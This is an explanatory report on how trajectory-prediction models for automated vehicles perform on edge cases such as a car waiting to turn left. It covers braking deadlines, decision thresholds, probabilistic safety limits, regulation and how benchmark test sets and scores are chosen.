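# Trajectory-prediction models on edge cases, and whether a planner can rely on them

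## Trajectory prediction in automated driving and the claim about edge cases

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds, based on how they have moved so far. Human drivers do this all the time, mostly without noticing. An automated vehicle has to compute these forecasts because it doesn't know what other road users intend to do. It then has to choose a speed and path that suit the forecast but are still safe if the forecast is wrong.

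In one scenario, an automated vehicle, which researchers call the ego vehicle, is approaching a junction without traffic lights at 50 km/h. It is going straight on and has the right of way. A human-driven car, the target vehicle, has stopped facing it, and its driver wants to turn left across the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle is 60 metres away, so it will arrive in a little over four seconds. The human driver can turn now, in front of it, or wait until it has passed. Traffic researchers call this decision gap acceptance, in which the driver either accepts or rejects the gap.

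### From sensors to steering

Engineers have usually split the driving task into separate modules since the DARPA Grand Challenges, the American driverless-vehicle races that began in 2004. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual chain. First, perception finds objects in camera images, laser range measurements and sometimes radar, and tracks each one over time. At the junction, its output amounts to "one car, in the oncoming left-turn lane, stationary". The trajectory predictor uses these tracks, usually with a map, to work out where each road user may go. The planner then chooses the ego vehicle's own path and speed, and a controller turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking. The chain repeats on fresh sensor data throughout those four seconds.

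The planner uses the forecasts mainly to rule out paths. According to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), it excludes those that could lead to a collision and selects a safe course from the rest. If the forecast shows the waiting car staying where it is, the ego vehicle can hold its speed. If it shows the car turning, the ego vehicle should slow down early, while gentle braking is still enough.

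Splitting the task this way lets engineers test and replace each part separately, but each module depends on what the previous one passes on. If perception filters out the slight forward creep of a car whose driver is about to go, the predictor cannot recover it.

### What a predictor takes in and puts out

Wang and colleagues write the task as a single function:

p(states over the next T_f seconds) = f(observations over the last T_h seconds)

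The observations are positions, speeds and headings, often with lane geometry and the state of traffic lights. The lengths of the observed past and the predicted future vary with the dataset. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded American traffic in which the predictor gets one second of past motion and must forecast the next eight seconds. In Argoverse 2, another large American dataset, the predictor gets five seconds and must forecast the next six.

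The left side of the equation is a probability distribution because more than one future can fit the same sensor data. The waiting car has been standing still, and until it moves, a driver about to go looks much the same as a driver about to wait. A predictor that has to output a single path will often be wrong. Training it to minimise its average error can make matters worse, because the path with the smallest average error may lie between the two real options. On that path, the car rolls halfway into the ego vehicle's lane and stays there, which hardly any driver does on purpose.

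Predictors therefore usually give several paths and attach a probability to each. *MotionLM* (2023) describes the Waymo benchmark as requiring six trajectories for each road user, each with a likelihood. For the waiting car, the output might be 70% for paths on which it stays put and 30% for paths on which it turns. The 30% matters because a planner given only the most likely path would drive on as though the car could not turn.

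### Kinds of predictor

The simplest predictor, constant-velocity extrapolation, assumes that every road user will keep its current speed and heading, so it forecasts that the waiting car will keep waiting until it pulls out. The Stanford AI Lab notes in its post on the predictor Trajectron++ that simple motion models sometimes beat state-of-the-art methods on real pedestrian data. Learned predictors instead extract patterns from recorded traffic. *Trajectron++* (2020) uses a recurrent network, which reads past positions one time step at a time and carries a memory forward. Its forecasts respect what a vehicle can physically do, and it can take the ego vehicle's own plan as an input, for example to predict what another driver will do if the ego vehicle holds its speed. Transformers replace the step-by-step reading with attention, a learned weighting of how much each piece of input matters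 to every other piece. *AgentFormer* (2021) applies attention across time and road users together, and *Wayformer* (2022) applies it to past motion, the map and traffic lights.

Wayformer forecasts each road user separately, which can go wrong at the junction if a pedestrian is about to cross the side street that the driver intends to turn into. The car completing its turn and the pedestrian stepping out may each be plausible, but together they would cause a collision that the driver and the pedestrian would both act to avoid. Joint predictors forecast all road users at once. *Scene Transformer* (2021), for instance, can assign likelihoods to whole scenes, in which the road users' futures have to be consistent with one another.

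Some driving systems have no separate predictor. A strictly end-to-end system is one network that turns sensor data directly into a plan or control commands, and it outputs no forecast for the waiting car that anyone could inspect. Wang and colleagues also describe a middle form, which keeps perception, prediction and planning as distinct parts but trains them together. Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe Tesla's prediction as an end-to-end model that works from camera images and Waymo's system as modular, though they add that outsiders can hardly tell which algorithms run in the cars. Asking whether a predictor is good enough to plan with makes most sense for modular systems and the middle form.

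### Displacement error, miss rate, and the two ways of testing

Most published results come as distances. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and real positions over the T time steps of the forecast, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖predicted position at t − real position at t‖

FDE = ‖predicted position at T − real position at T‖

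Suppose a predictor gives a single path on which the waiting car pulls away steadily and is 12 metres from its starting point after four seconds, but the real car doesn't move. The FDE is 12 metres. The ADE is only about 4 metres, because the predicted car was still close to its starting point for the first second or two.

When a model predicts several paths, researchers usually score only the best one and report its error as minADE or minFDE. If a car stands still and one of six predicted paths has it standing still, both errors are zero, even if the model gave that path a probability of 1%. The Stanford AI Lab considers this kind of score inappropriate for automated driving because picking the best path requires knowledge of the future, which the planner does not have. Some variants partly fix this problem, such as Brier-minFDE, which adds (1 − p)² to the distance, where p is the probability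 of the best path. The forecast above would then score 0.98 instead of zero.

The miss rate is the share of road users for whom no predicted path came close enough to where they actually went. The original Argoverse benchmark sets the limit at 2 metres from the true end point. Waymo's benchmark varies the limit with the road user's initial speed and other factors.

Current predictors do well on these scores in everyday traffic. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) ran four recent models on Argoverse 2 using *STEP*, a testing platform from Delft University of Technology. Given 4.5 seconds of past motion, sampled four times a second, the best of Wayformer's six predicted paths was off by an average of 0.83 metres over the next six seconds and 1.37 metres at the end, with a miss rate of about 9%. The end-point error rose to 3.87 metres when a single forecast had to fit all road users in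 the scene at once. This test is harder, but more useful if the pedestrian and the turning car both matter.

All these figures come from open-loop tests, in which the researcher compares the model's forecast with a recording and the forecast has no effect on what happens. In a closed-loop test, the forecast feeds a planner, the planner moves a vehicle (usually in simulation), and the other road users may respond. Suppose that in the recording the ego vehicle kept its speed and the other driver waited. A planner that wrongly expects the other driver to turn will brake, and that driver, seeing the car slow down, may well decide to go. An open-loop test can't capture this response because the recording shows only the driver waiting. Wang and colleagues complain that the common benchmarks sit at two extremes, with some scoring forecasts in isolation, using clean inputs and no planner, and others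 scoring the driving but providing little or no information about the forecasts behind it.

### The 2023 claim

A good average score doesn't show how a predictor does on edge cases, the rare situations in which a wrong forecast could contribute to a crash. In *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2023) looked for such cases in three settings: lane changes on motorways, entries to roundabouts, and left turns like the one at the junction. They picked out the most unintuitive decisions, such as a driver accepting a very small gap or refusing a very large one, and reserved them for testing. They concluded that on these cases "most models often performed only slightly better than a random predictor at best". They added that there currently seemed to be no model on which a planner could rely "to substantially increase the effectiveness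 of an autonomous vehicle's driving style in every scenario".

The practical conclusion, in the second half of the claim, is about driving less timidly. Schumann and colleagues start from the problem that automated vehicles waste time because they cannot reliably predict what people will do. If a planner cannot predict whether a car waiting at the junction will turn, it can stay safe by slowing down for every waiting car. This wastes time, and Schumann and colleagues point out that it can also be a hazard, since drivers behind do not expect such caution and may run into the back of the vehicle. A reliable predictor would let the automated vehicle keep its speed when the other driver is going to wait, but they found none that they would trust to deliver this gain everywhere. They did not measure how often automated vehicles crash, and a vehicle whose planner brakes whenever in doubt could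 be quite safe even with a poor predictor.

"Random" here means that the models' predictions of whether the driver accepts the gap are being compared to a coin toss. It doesn't mean that the models predict random paths across the junction.

The result does not carry over to ordinary traffic either. In the STEP experiments, Schumann and colleagues also tested their four models on randomly chosen gaps at German roundabouts. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a driver who went than to one who yielded, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99, even for versions trained mostly on data from American streets. The predicted probabilities were much less accurate, missing the observed frequencies by 26 to 50 percentage points on average, depending on the model and its training. Such a model is good at distinguishing drivers who will go from drivers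 who will yield, but a planner could not take its "30%" to mean three times in ten. The comparison with 2023 is loose, since the models differ and roundabouts were generally the easiest setting in the earlier study too. Even so, the high AUCs are hard to reconcile with the idea that predictors are near chance in general.

The paper makes a stronger claim in its abstract, where the tested models "all show themselves to be unreliable in the most safety-critical situations", than in its conclusion, which uses "most" and "often". The evidence is also fairly limited. Only two of the six models, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, predict full trajectories. The other four are simpler classifiers that output only the probability of accepting the gap. Schumann and colleagues themselves advise treating the results with care because the datasets were small and the models few. They did not test Wayformer.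 *SAIL* (2026) offers milder support, reporting that its own prediction errors generally grow with collision risk.

So the 2023 result is a good reason to distrust a predictor that has only a low average error to show for itself. It cannot settle whether some other predictor, in some other vehicle, is good enough. Somebody who has to judge that needs answers to a series of questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

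1. What does the planner have to know about the waiting car, and how late can the answer come and still be of use?
2. Which cases belong in the test, and which score reflects what the planner needs?
3. How have predictors done on edge cases so far, including the models that came after 2023?
4. When a predictor fails, is the cause missing training data, a flaw in the model, or a future that nobody could have read from the past?
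5. Does a better forecast lead to better driving once a planner acts on it?
6. How can a planner stay safe when the forecast may be wrong?
7. What does the record of driverless vehicles on public roads add?
8. What would make predictors reliable on the cases where they now fail?

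## What a planner needs from a prediction, and by when

The planner mainly needs a prediction of whether the waiting car will enter the ego vehicle's lane before the ego vehicle gets there, and it needs that prediction while there is still room to stop. In their 2023 benchmark, Schumann and colleagues defined this deadline precisely, using a timeline of four moments.

### The gap timeline

They call the patch of road where the two vehicles' paths overlap the contested space. The gap opens when no other vehicle is left between the ego vehicle and the contested space, and closes when the ego vehicle enters it. Suppose that, at the junction, a van ahead of the ego vehicle clears the contested space when the ego vehicle is 60 metres short of it. At a steady 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the ego vehicle enters 4.3 seconds later. The driver of the target vehicle accepts the gap by entering before then.

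The fourth moment, the critical time, lies between the opening and the closing of the gap. It is the last moment at which the ego vehicle can still prevent a collision by safe braking, even if the other driver behaves maliciously, say by pulling out and stopping across the lane. A vehicle braking at a deceleration a from a speed v needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 3 m/s², which is firm but leaves the driver behind a chance to react, that comes to about 32 metres. The ego vehicle covers the first 28 of its 60 metres in 2.0 seconds, so the critical time is at 2.0 on the clock, or 2.3 seconds before arrival. In general:

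time from critical time to arrival = v / (2a)

The arrival time here assumes that the vehicle doesn't brake. Braking to a stop takes twice as long, 4.6 seconds, because the vehicle is slowing down throughout.

If the waiting car enters the contested space at 1.5 seconds, the ego vehicle can still brake normally. If it enters at 3 seconds, the ego vehicle can no longer be sure of avoiding a crash, and Schumann and colleagues count this as a critically accepted gap. Their frequency depends heavily on the setting. In the left-turn data, from a driving simulator, 369 of the 703 accepted gaps were critical. At German roundabouts, 33 of 662 were, and in motorway lane changes, none were.

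### How braking moves the deadline

The critical time depends on the deceleration chosen as the limit for safe braking. Schumann and colleagues deliberately choose a limit below the vehicle's maximum. The table shows the deceleration needed to stop the ego vehicle just short of the contested space, depending on when it starts to brake.

| Distance left | Time left at 50 km/h | Deceleration needed to stop |
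|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 4.3 s | 1.6 m/s² |
| 45 m | 3.2 s | 2.1 m/s² |
| 32 m | 2.3 s | 3.0 m/s² |
| 16 m | 1.2 s | 6.0 m/s² |
| 12 m | 0.9 s | 8.0 m/s² |

If an engineer accepts braking at 6 m/s², the critical time moves from 2.3 to 1.2 seconds before arrival. The predictor then has over a second longer to observe the waiting car, but the passengers get an emergency stop whenever the forecast changes late, and a driver following closely may hit the ego vehicle from behind. On a slippery road the critical time comes earlier. If the surface safely allows only 1.5 m/s², stopping takes 64 metres, and the critical time passes before the gap opens.

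The last useful moment for a prediction also depends on computing time, so Schumann and colleagues subtract a small allowance for it from the critical time. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 1.4 metres during every tenth of a second of computing.

A forecast that arrives after the critical time is useless in their sense because it comes too late for safe braking. "Useless" is a little strong, since for another second or so the forecast may still trigger an emergency stop that avoids the crash or makes it less severe. But a planner should not regularly depend on emergency stops.

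Well before the critical time, the planner can easily recover from a wrong forecast. If the predictor wrongly expects the car to stay put when the ego vehicle is 60 metres away, and the car pulls out at once, the planner can stop by braking at only 1.6 m/s². If the predictor wrongly expects the car to turn, the planner can slow down, then speed up again when the car doesn't move. The planner can also wait a moment for more data, which may show what the car is going to do.

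Suppose the waiting car is 4 metres from the ego vehicle's lane and accelerates at 2 m/s², so that it reaches the lane 2 seconds after it starts moving. If it enters the lane at 3 seconds on the clock, it started moving at 1 second, and the predictor has a full second of movement to observe before the critical time. Schumann and colleagues note that the onset of movement reveals the driver's intention in most cases. If the car instead enters at 4.2 seconds, it started moving at 2.2 seconds, just after the critical time, so the predictor can at best give the planner a probability that the car will enter.

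### What each mistake costs

At the critical time, the planner either brakes or holds its speed. If it brakes for a driver who was going to wait, the false alarm causes an unnecessary harsh stop. If it holds its speed and the driver goes, the predictor has missed an acceptance and the cars may crash. Schumann and colleagues regard a missed acceptance as a mistake to avoid "at all costs", and they designed TNR-PR, their score for this moment, to allow none.

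A planner can't brake for every non-zero probability, though, since the probability is never quite zero. A simple rule comes from comparing expected costs. Let p be the probability that the other driver goes, C_brake the cost of a needless stop, and C_crash the cost of a crash. Assume for now that braking always prevents the crash and that not braking always causes it if the driver goes. Then:

expected cost of braking = (1 − p) × C_brake

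expected cost of holding speed = p × C_crash

Braking is the cheaper choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which is the case when

p > C_brake / (C_brake + C_crash)

If a crash is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the planner should brake when the probability that the car will go is above 1/1001, or about 0.001.

The ratio is only an illustration, and the threshold depends on the assumptions. If just one in ten unbraked encounters ended in a crash, because the turning car usually clears the lane in time, the threshold would rise to about 0.01. If a crash is as bad as a hundred thousand needless stops, which seems more realistic when people are badly hurt, the threshold would instead fall to 0.00001.

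With a threshold this low, only the small probabilities affect the decision. If a predictor outputs 30% when the true figure is 60%, the planner brakes either way. But the planner will hold its speed when it should have stopped if the predictor outputs 0.05% and the true figure is 0.5%. The decision here depends on a tenth of one percentage point, and the probabilities in the STEP experiments were far less accurate than that.

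Some predictors can't produce a probability as low as the 0.1% threshold. Schumann and colleagues estimate the probability of acceptance from a model that outputs many equally likely paths by counting the share that enter the contested space before the gap closes. With 100 paths, the smallest share above zero is 1%, ten times the threshold. Finding no turning path among the 100 isn't reassuring either, because if the model's own probability of a turn were 1%, a random draw of 100 paths would still contain no turn about 37% of the time.

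### Relying on a forecast to save time, or to stay safe

A planner can rely on a predictor in two quite different ways. In the first, a fixed rule keeps the vehicle safe and the forecast only saves time. Suppose the planner slows to 30 km/h whenever a car is waiting to turn. From that speed the ego vehicle can stop in under 12 metres, and the critical time moves to 1.4 seconds before arrival. This leaves much less time in which the waiting driver could turn unexpectedly when the ego vehicle can no longer stop. Slowing down adds a couple of seconds at every such junction. A forecast can reduce that delay by helping the planner choose when to start slowing and when to speed up again, so long as the rule still sets the maximum speed at each distance.

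For this use, the predictor must predict early whether a driver will go or wait, and be right most of the time. When it is wrong, the car loses seconds or brakes harder. A few hundred recorded gaps are enough for a rough estimate of how often it is right.

In the second use, the planner holds 50 km/h past the 32-metre mark because of the forecast. A missed acceptance can then cause a crash, so the predictor has to estimate small probabilities accurately, including those for drivers who behave oddly. Showing that it does takes far more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.001, a tester needs about 3,000 independent interactions without a failure. The left-turn data in the 2023 benchmark contained about 1,400 gaps in total.

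The two uses are harder to separate than they look. Even at 30 km/h, the ego vehicle eventually gets too close to stop if the waiting driver pulls out. A planner that required being able to stop whatever the other driver did would never get past a waiting car. Every planner therefore has to rely at that point on either the predictor or an assumption, for example that a stationary driver who has to give way will not pull out when the ego vehicle is 10 metres away. Anyone assessing a predictor should find out which one the planner relies on, because the accuracy required of the predictor differs by several orders of magnitude between the two cases.

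### How small risks add up

A risk of 0.001 sounds small, but a vehicle takes it again and again. If each interaction carries a 0.001 chance of failure and the interactions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 of them is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

A city car that passes 20 waiting drivers an hour will pass 1,000 in 50 hours. Most waiting drivers pose much less risk than this, and failures are not independent. A predictor that mispredicts one kind of driver will do so everywhere, in every car that runs it, so failures cluster. Clustering lowers the chance of seeing at least one failure in a given thousand drivers, but the expected number is still one.

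In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) make the same kind of calculation for planners with a formal guarantee. Such a planner keeps the ego vehicle out of a region that should contain the other vehicle's true path with probability 1 − δ. If δ is 0.001 for every 10 seconds of driving, the guarantee allows a violation about every three hours. They estimate from American crash statistics that human drivers achieve a δ below 10⁻⁷, and they want automated vehicles to reach 10⁻⁸, or one violation in roughly 280,000 hours.

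The planners they found in the literature fell far short of this. The lowest δ in use was 0.001, for models that assume human deviations follow a Gaussian distribution. The lowest was 0.01 for models that treat drivers as roughly rational or as switching between a few hidden intentions, and 0.05 for Bayesian neural networks, which estimate the uncertainty of their own output.

A stated δ is also only as reliable as the model of human behaviour behind it. Cheng and colleagues tested this on drone recordings of German motorways and made the test as easy as they could. They compared each test vehicle only with training vehicles that had moved almost identically for two seconds in similar surroundings. They gave the models each driver's target lane and checked only the first two seconds of each forecast, assuming the planner would then replan.

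Even so, the Gaussian model was reliable only down to a δ of about 0.01. Below that, the learned models often got the probability of rare events wrong by several orders of magnitude. Combining up to four Gaussians didn't help. Widening the region didn't solve the problem either, because at five standard deviations it extended into the neighbouring lanes and left other cars hardly any room to drive alongside.

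Quantile regression avoids assuming any particular curve. It draws the boundary directly from the data, so that a share δ of recorded paths falls outside. The trouble is that for a tiny δ there are hardly any paths outside to learn from. Cheng and colleagues found that the smallest δ the method could get right shrank in proportion to the amount of data. Extrapolated to 10⁻⁸, this would take trillions of kilometres of recorded driving, while all cars and trucks in the United States together drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. A result from learning theory points the same way. The number of examples N that a model needs in order to guarantee an error below δ grows at least as fast as

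(1/δ) × ln(1/δ) + VC/δ

where VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the model is. So a cleverer method would not escape the problem, at least as long as it treats human behaviour purely as a random process to be learned from data.

The 10⁻⁸ figure warrants some caution because it is extrapolated over many orders of magnitude from a single set of motorway recordings. More importantly, a violation here means only that the other car left the predicted region. For a crash, the car must also end up where the ego vehicle is, and emergency braking must fail. Cheng and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that engineers rarely require 10⁻⁸ of a single module, because independent backups can compensate for one another's failures, but they think independence is a fair assumption for sensors and not for predictions of human behaviour. They are right about two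 predictors trained on the same traffic, but emergency braking that reacts to the other car's current position seems much more independent.

They propose replacing some of the statistics with rules of behaviour that drivers must obey, for instance that nobody pretends to yield and then speeds up to hit the merging car. This usefully makes the planner's assumptions explicit, but it offers no protection in edge cases where drivers break the rules.

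### What standards and regulations require

The main standards and rules for automated driving do not appear to set a numerical threshold that a predictor must meet. Engineers usually cite two voluntary standards, ISO 21448 and UL 4600. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when every component works as designed, such as those caused by a wrong forecast. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough, should cover. Both are generally understood to leave the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer.

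The new United Nations rules follow the same approach. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted identical requirements for automated driving systems under two separate treaties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The version under the 1958 treaty, whose members recognize each other's approvals, is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and more than a fifth of them must do so to block it. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027. Under the other treaty, to which the United States and China belong, each country decides what to put into its own law.

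The requirements on driving are qualitative. The law firm Sidley quotes the January draft as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. The system must also detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In March, the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Some provisions were still open then, so the final wording may differ in detail. A draft guidance document from May, listed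 in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), explains the requirements without adding obligations.

This leaves the manufacturer to work out how accurate its predictor has to be and to defend that figure to an authority. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the manufacturer allows one crash with a turning car per million hours, and its vehicles pass 20 waiting drivers an hour. The allowed crash risk is then 5 × 10⁻⁸ per waiting driver. Suppose also that one waiting driver in a thousand pulls out after the critical time, and that when the predictor misses such a driver, emergency braking or the other driver's own reaction still prevents the crash 99 times in 100. The predictor may then miss 0.5% of these drivers. If the backup works only 9 times in 10, the limit falls to 0.05%, so a predictor that passes in one vehicle could fail in another with a weaker backup.

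## How to choose the test cases and the score

Once a manufacturer has worked out how many turning drivers its predictor can acceptably miss, it has to measure how many the predictor does miss. The result depends heavily on which encounters the test includes and how the tester scores the forecasts. The same model can look excellent on one set of waiting cars and worse than a coin toss on another.

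### Random samples and tagged scenarios

The simplest method is a random split, which means training the model on a randomly chosen portion of the recorded encounters and testing it on the rest. Schumann and colleagues used 80% for training and 20% for testing. The test measures how well the model does on traffic like the recorded traffic, with common and rare situations in their usual proportions. But most recorded traffic is uneventful. In *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022) found that about 53% of the road users in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset stood still the whole time.

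The recordings were sorted with eleven tags. Some describe the path (straight or not), some the behaviour (starting, stopping, standing still), and others how long the sensors had tracked the road user before the forecast. One tag marks the road users scored in Waymo's prediction challenge, about 7% of the total, which Waymo selected for interesting behaviour. Road users that stand still and then set off make up 18% of the whole dataset but only about 0.08% of that selection. A high rank in the challenge is therefore almost no evidence that a model can predict road users setting off from a standstill, such as a car waiting at a junction.

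Tagging can also reverse a ranking. MotionCNN, a neural network that came third in the 2021 challenge, did far better than constant-velocity extrapolation on the selected vehicles but worse on the others. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't quite fair, because MotionCNN had trained only on the selected road users. But someone choosing a predictor from the challenge results alone would not have known that it did worse on the other vehicles.

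Tagging the test cases does not make up for a poorly chosen score. For vehicles that started moving, constant-velocity extrapolation had the lowest minADE of the three models tested, although it can never predict that a stationary car will start. If a car stands for most of the eight seconds and then pulls away, a forecast that it stays put has a small average error, but it misses the departure, which is what matters to the planner.

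### Ranking cases by difficulty

A tester who doesn't want to define manoeuvres by hand can use a simple model to find the hard cases. Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025), in *LongComp*, measured difficulty with a Kalman filter, which here extrapolates a road user's recent motion. They averaged its position errors at two, four and six seconds, and rated cases with larger average errors as harder.

This takes little compute and needs no labels. At the junction, however, the filter predicts that a stationary car will stay where it is, so drivers who wait get a difficulty near zero and drivers who turn get a high one. A test made up of the hardest cases would contain only drivers who turned, and a useless model that always predicts a turn would pass it.

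Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2023), in *CRITERIA*, ranked cases by the average error of the five models they were comparing and called the worst 10% hard. They also divided the cases by whether the nearby road included a turn and by how far the vehicle travelled, which gave twelve groups. HiVT, the most accurate of the five models overall, was the best at producing paths that kept to the road and to normal acceleration in all four easy groups, but the worst in three of the four hard groups.

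A weakness of this ranking is that the test cases depend on the models being tested. If four of the five models share a flaw, the cases that expose it fill the hard groups, and the fifth model looks better than it is. Replacing one model also changes the test set for all the others. Ranking the cases with a fixed reference model, such as the Kalman filter, at least keeps them the same across comparisons.

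### The trap in choosing cases by their outcome

The extreme split of the 2023 benchmark has a related problem. It reserves the most unintuitive decisions for the test set, but whether a decision is unintuitive depends on what the driver did, which nobody knows at the moment of prediction. This affects how to interpret the claim of near-random performance.

Suppose the test set holds two accepted gaps, of 2 and 3 seconds, and two rejected gaps, of 7 and 8 seconds. A sensible model rates larger gaps as more likely to be accepted. The AUC compares every accepted gap with every rejected one, and in all four pairs the model gives the rejected gap the higher score. Its AUC is therefore 0, while random guessing would score 0.5.

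This can happen even if the model has no flaw. Suppose drivers accept 20% of 3-second gaps and 80% of 7-second gaps, nothing else about the drivers is observable, and the recordings contain 1,000 gaps of each size. The best possible model predicts acceptance probabilities of exactly 20% and 80%, and its AUC over all 2,000 gaps is 0.80. The surprising decisions are the 200 accepted short gaps and the 200 rejected long ones. They make up 20% of the data, the same share as in the benchmark, and on them alone the same model has an AUC of 0.

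The extreme split also keeps these cases out of training. In the example, the remaining 1,600 gaps contain no accepted short gap and no rejected long one. Because of this distribution shift, a model trained on them learns that drivers never accept a 3-second gap, and it outputs 0% when the true figure is 20%. At the 0.1% braking threshold calculated earlier, the planner would brake for the waiting car if given 20%, but it drives on if given 0%. A model that outputs 20% and one that outputs 0% both have an AUC of 0 on the extreme test set, so the score does not distinguish the usable model from the dangerous one.

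These figures are this report's own arithmetic, not results from the benchmark, whose models used motion as well as gap size. A good model could use the motion of a car that creeps forward before accepting a short gap. How closely the real test sets resembled the example depends on how much the sizes of the accepted and rejected gaps overlapped. Still, 0.5 is a misleading reference point for such a test, because a model that relies on gap size scores well below it, and a model that scores 0.6 may have extracted a good deal of information from the motion. A better reference would be the score of a simple model that uses only gap size on the same cases.

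The extreme split can reasonably be defended because the ego vehicle may hit drivers who turn across a short gap, and a random test set contains few of them. Good results on thousands of easy encounters can then offset failures on the dangerous ones, which Schumann and colleagues wanted to prevent. They also reported results for random and extreme splits side by side, and acknowledged that the extreme split makes models extrapolate beyond their training data.

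The defence works better for the half of the test set made up of accepted short gaps, which can end in a crash, than for the half made up of rejected long gaps. If the planner brakes for nothing at a rejected long gap, it loses a few seconds, which matters for a benchmark about timid driving but much less for safety. The danger of these cases is a reason to examine them closely, but it doesn't make the AUC a good way to summarise them.

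### Splits that separate surprise from unfamiliarity

A model could do poorly on the extreme split because the test cases were chosen for their surprising outcomes, because similar cases were removed from training, or both. Two further splits of the same recordings would separate the two effects.

| Cases used for the test | Similar cases left in training? | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
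| A random sample of all gaps | Yes | Performance on ordinary traffic |
| Surprising decisions within a random sample | Yes | Surprise alone |
| All very short and very long gaps, whatever the driver did | No | Unfamiliar gap sizes alone |
| All surprising decisions (the extreme split) | No | Surprise and unfamiliarity together |

If a model does badly on drivers' surprising decisions even when its training data included similar ones, more data of the same kind may not help much, because the drivers' past motion may not be enough to predict what they will do. If it does badly only when the training data lacked such decisions, collecting more examples of them is worth trying.

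The split in the second row leaves few test cases, because it keeps only the surprising fifth of a test set that is itself a fifth of the data. For the benchmark's left-turn recordings, that would be fewer than 60 gaps. The tester can instead divide the data into five parts and train five models, each tested on the part left out of its training, so that every surprising decision is tested once.

Schumann and colleagues left room in their software for a measure of how similar the test cases are to the training cases, but had no method for calculating it. With such a measure, a tester could plot a model's error against how unfamiliar each case is.

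LongComp comes closer to separating the two effects. Stoler and colleagues used only past data to describe each road user by two contexts. The ego context covers the road user's own motion, its lane and nearby stop signs or traffic lights. ("Ego" here means the road user whose path the model predicts, not the automated vehicle.) The social context covers the surrounding road users, including how fast they are closing in. They sorted each context into eleven clusters, which gives up to 121 combinations.

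They then kept some combinations of contexts out of training. In the closed-world test, both contexts appear in the training data, but never together. For example, the data may include cars waiting to turn and cars with a fast vehicle approaching, but no car waiting to turn while a fast vehicle approaches. In the open-world test, at least one of the two contexts is absent from the training data.

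Because the contexts come from the past, a held-out group contains both drivers who went and drivers who waited, so a model can't pass by always predicting the surprising outcome. Outcomes do affect the selection indirectly, since Stoler and colleagues held out the contexts with the highest average Kalman error, but this selects whole groups and doesn't change the mix of outcomes within each group.

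The design also keeps difficulty roughly constant across the two test sets. By the Kalman measure, both were about 20% harder than the data used for comparison, but accuracy fell about three times as much in the open-world test. Difficulty alone can't explain that, so most of the extra loss presumably comes from unfamiliarity. Stoler and colleagues split the data by road user, not by scene, so one car can be in the training data while another at the same junction at the same moment is in the test data. This possible leak may make the test a little too easy.

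The clusters don't correspond directly to danger. A held-out combination is unusual and hard to extrapolate to, but a wrong forecast in it may not affect the ego vehicle. Someone testing a predictor for the junction would still have to pick the combinations where a waiting car could cross the ego vehicle's path.

### Altered inputs and recorded near-crashes

A tester can make ordinary cases harder by changing the input, instead of looking for rare ones. In *Beyond ADE and FDE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored AgentFormer on the same 9,041 samples with and without the map, and its average error was about 6% higher without it. Since the cases are otherwise identical, the difference shows how much the model depends on the map. This method also avoids selecting cases by outcome.

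The tester can also alter cases to imitate faults that a vehicle will meet, for example by shifting the tracked positions slightly, hiding a car for half a second, or supplying an outdated map. Abdel Madjid and colleagues note that developers train models on clean past tracks, while the tracks available in a moving vehicle are often noisy or incomplete. For the car at the junction, a few centimetres of tracking noise could hide the first sign of movement or produce a false one.

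An altered test case is less trustworthy when the alteration would have changed the drivers' behaviour. Suppose a recorded driver waits for a pedestrian before turning, and the tester deletes the pedestrian. The driver in the recording still waits, so a model that predicts a turn is marked wrong, even though the real driver might well have turned if the road had been clear. Changing the sensors' view of the scene is safer than changing the scene itself, because the real drivers would have acted the same way.

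Recorded near-crashes, by contrast, don't require a tester to guess which situations are dangerous. Someone really did pull out too late, and someone else braked or swerved to avoid them. But Stoler and colleagues observe that truly safety-critical scenarios are rare or missing in large datasets. Near-crashes also have the outcome-selection problem, since an encounter becomes a near-crash only because somebody behaved unexpectedly.

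The tester can fix this by adding ordinary encounters that looked the same beforehand. For each driver who pulled out 3 seconds ahead of an approaching car, the tester collects drivers who faced the same gap, at a similar speed and with a similar view, but waited. The tester can then measure how often the model misses a dangerous driver in the near-crashes and how often it raises a false alarm in the matched encounters. To estimate probabilities as well, the tester has to weight the two groups by how often each occurs in traffic, because near-crashes would otherwise be far too common in the test.

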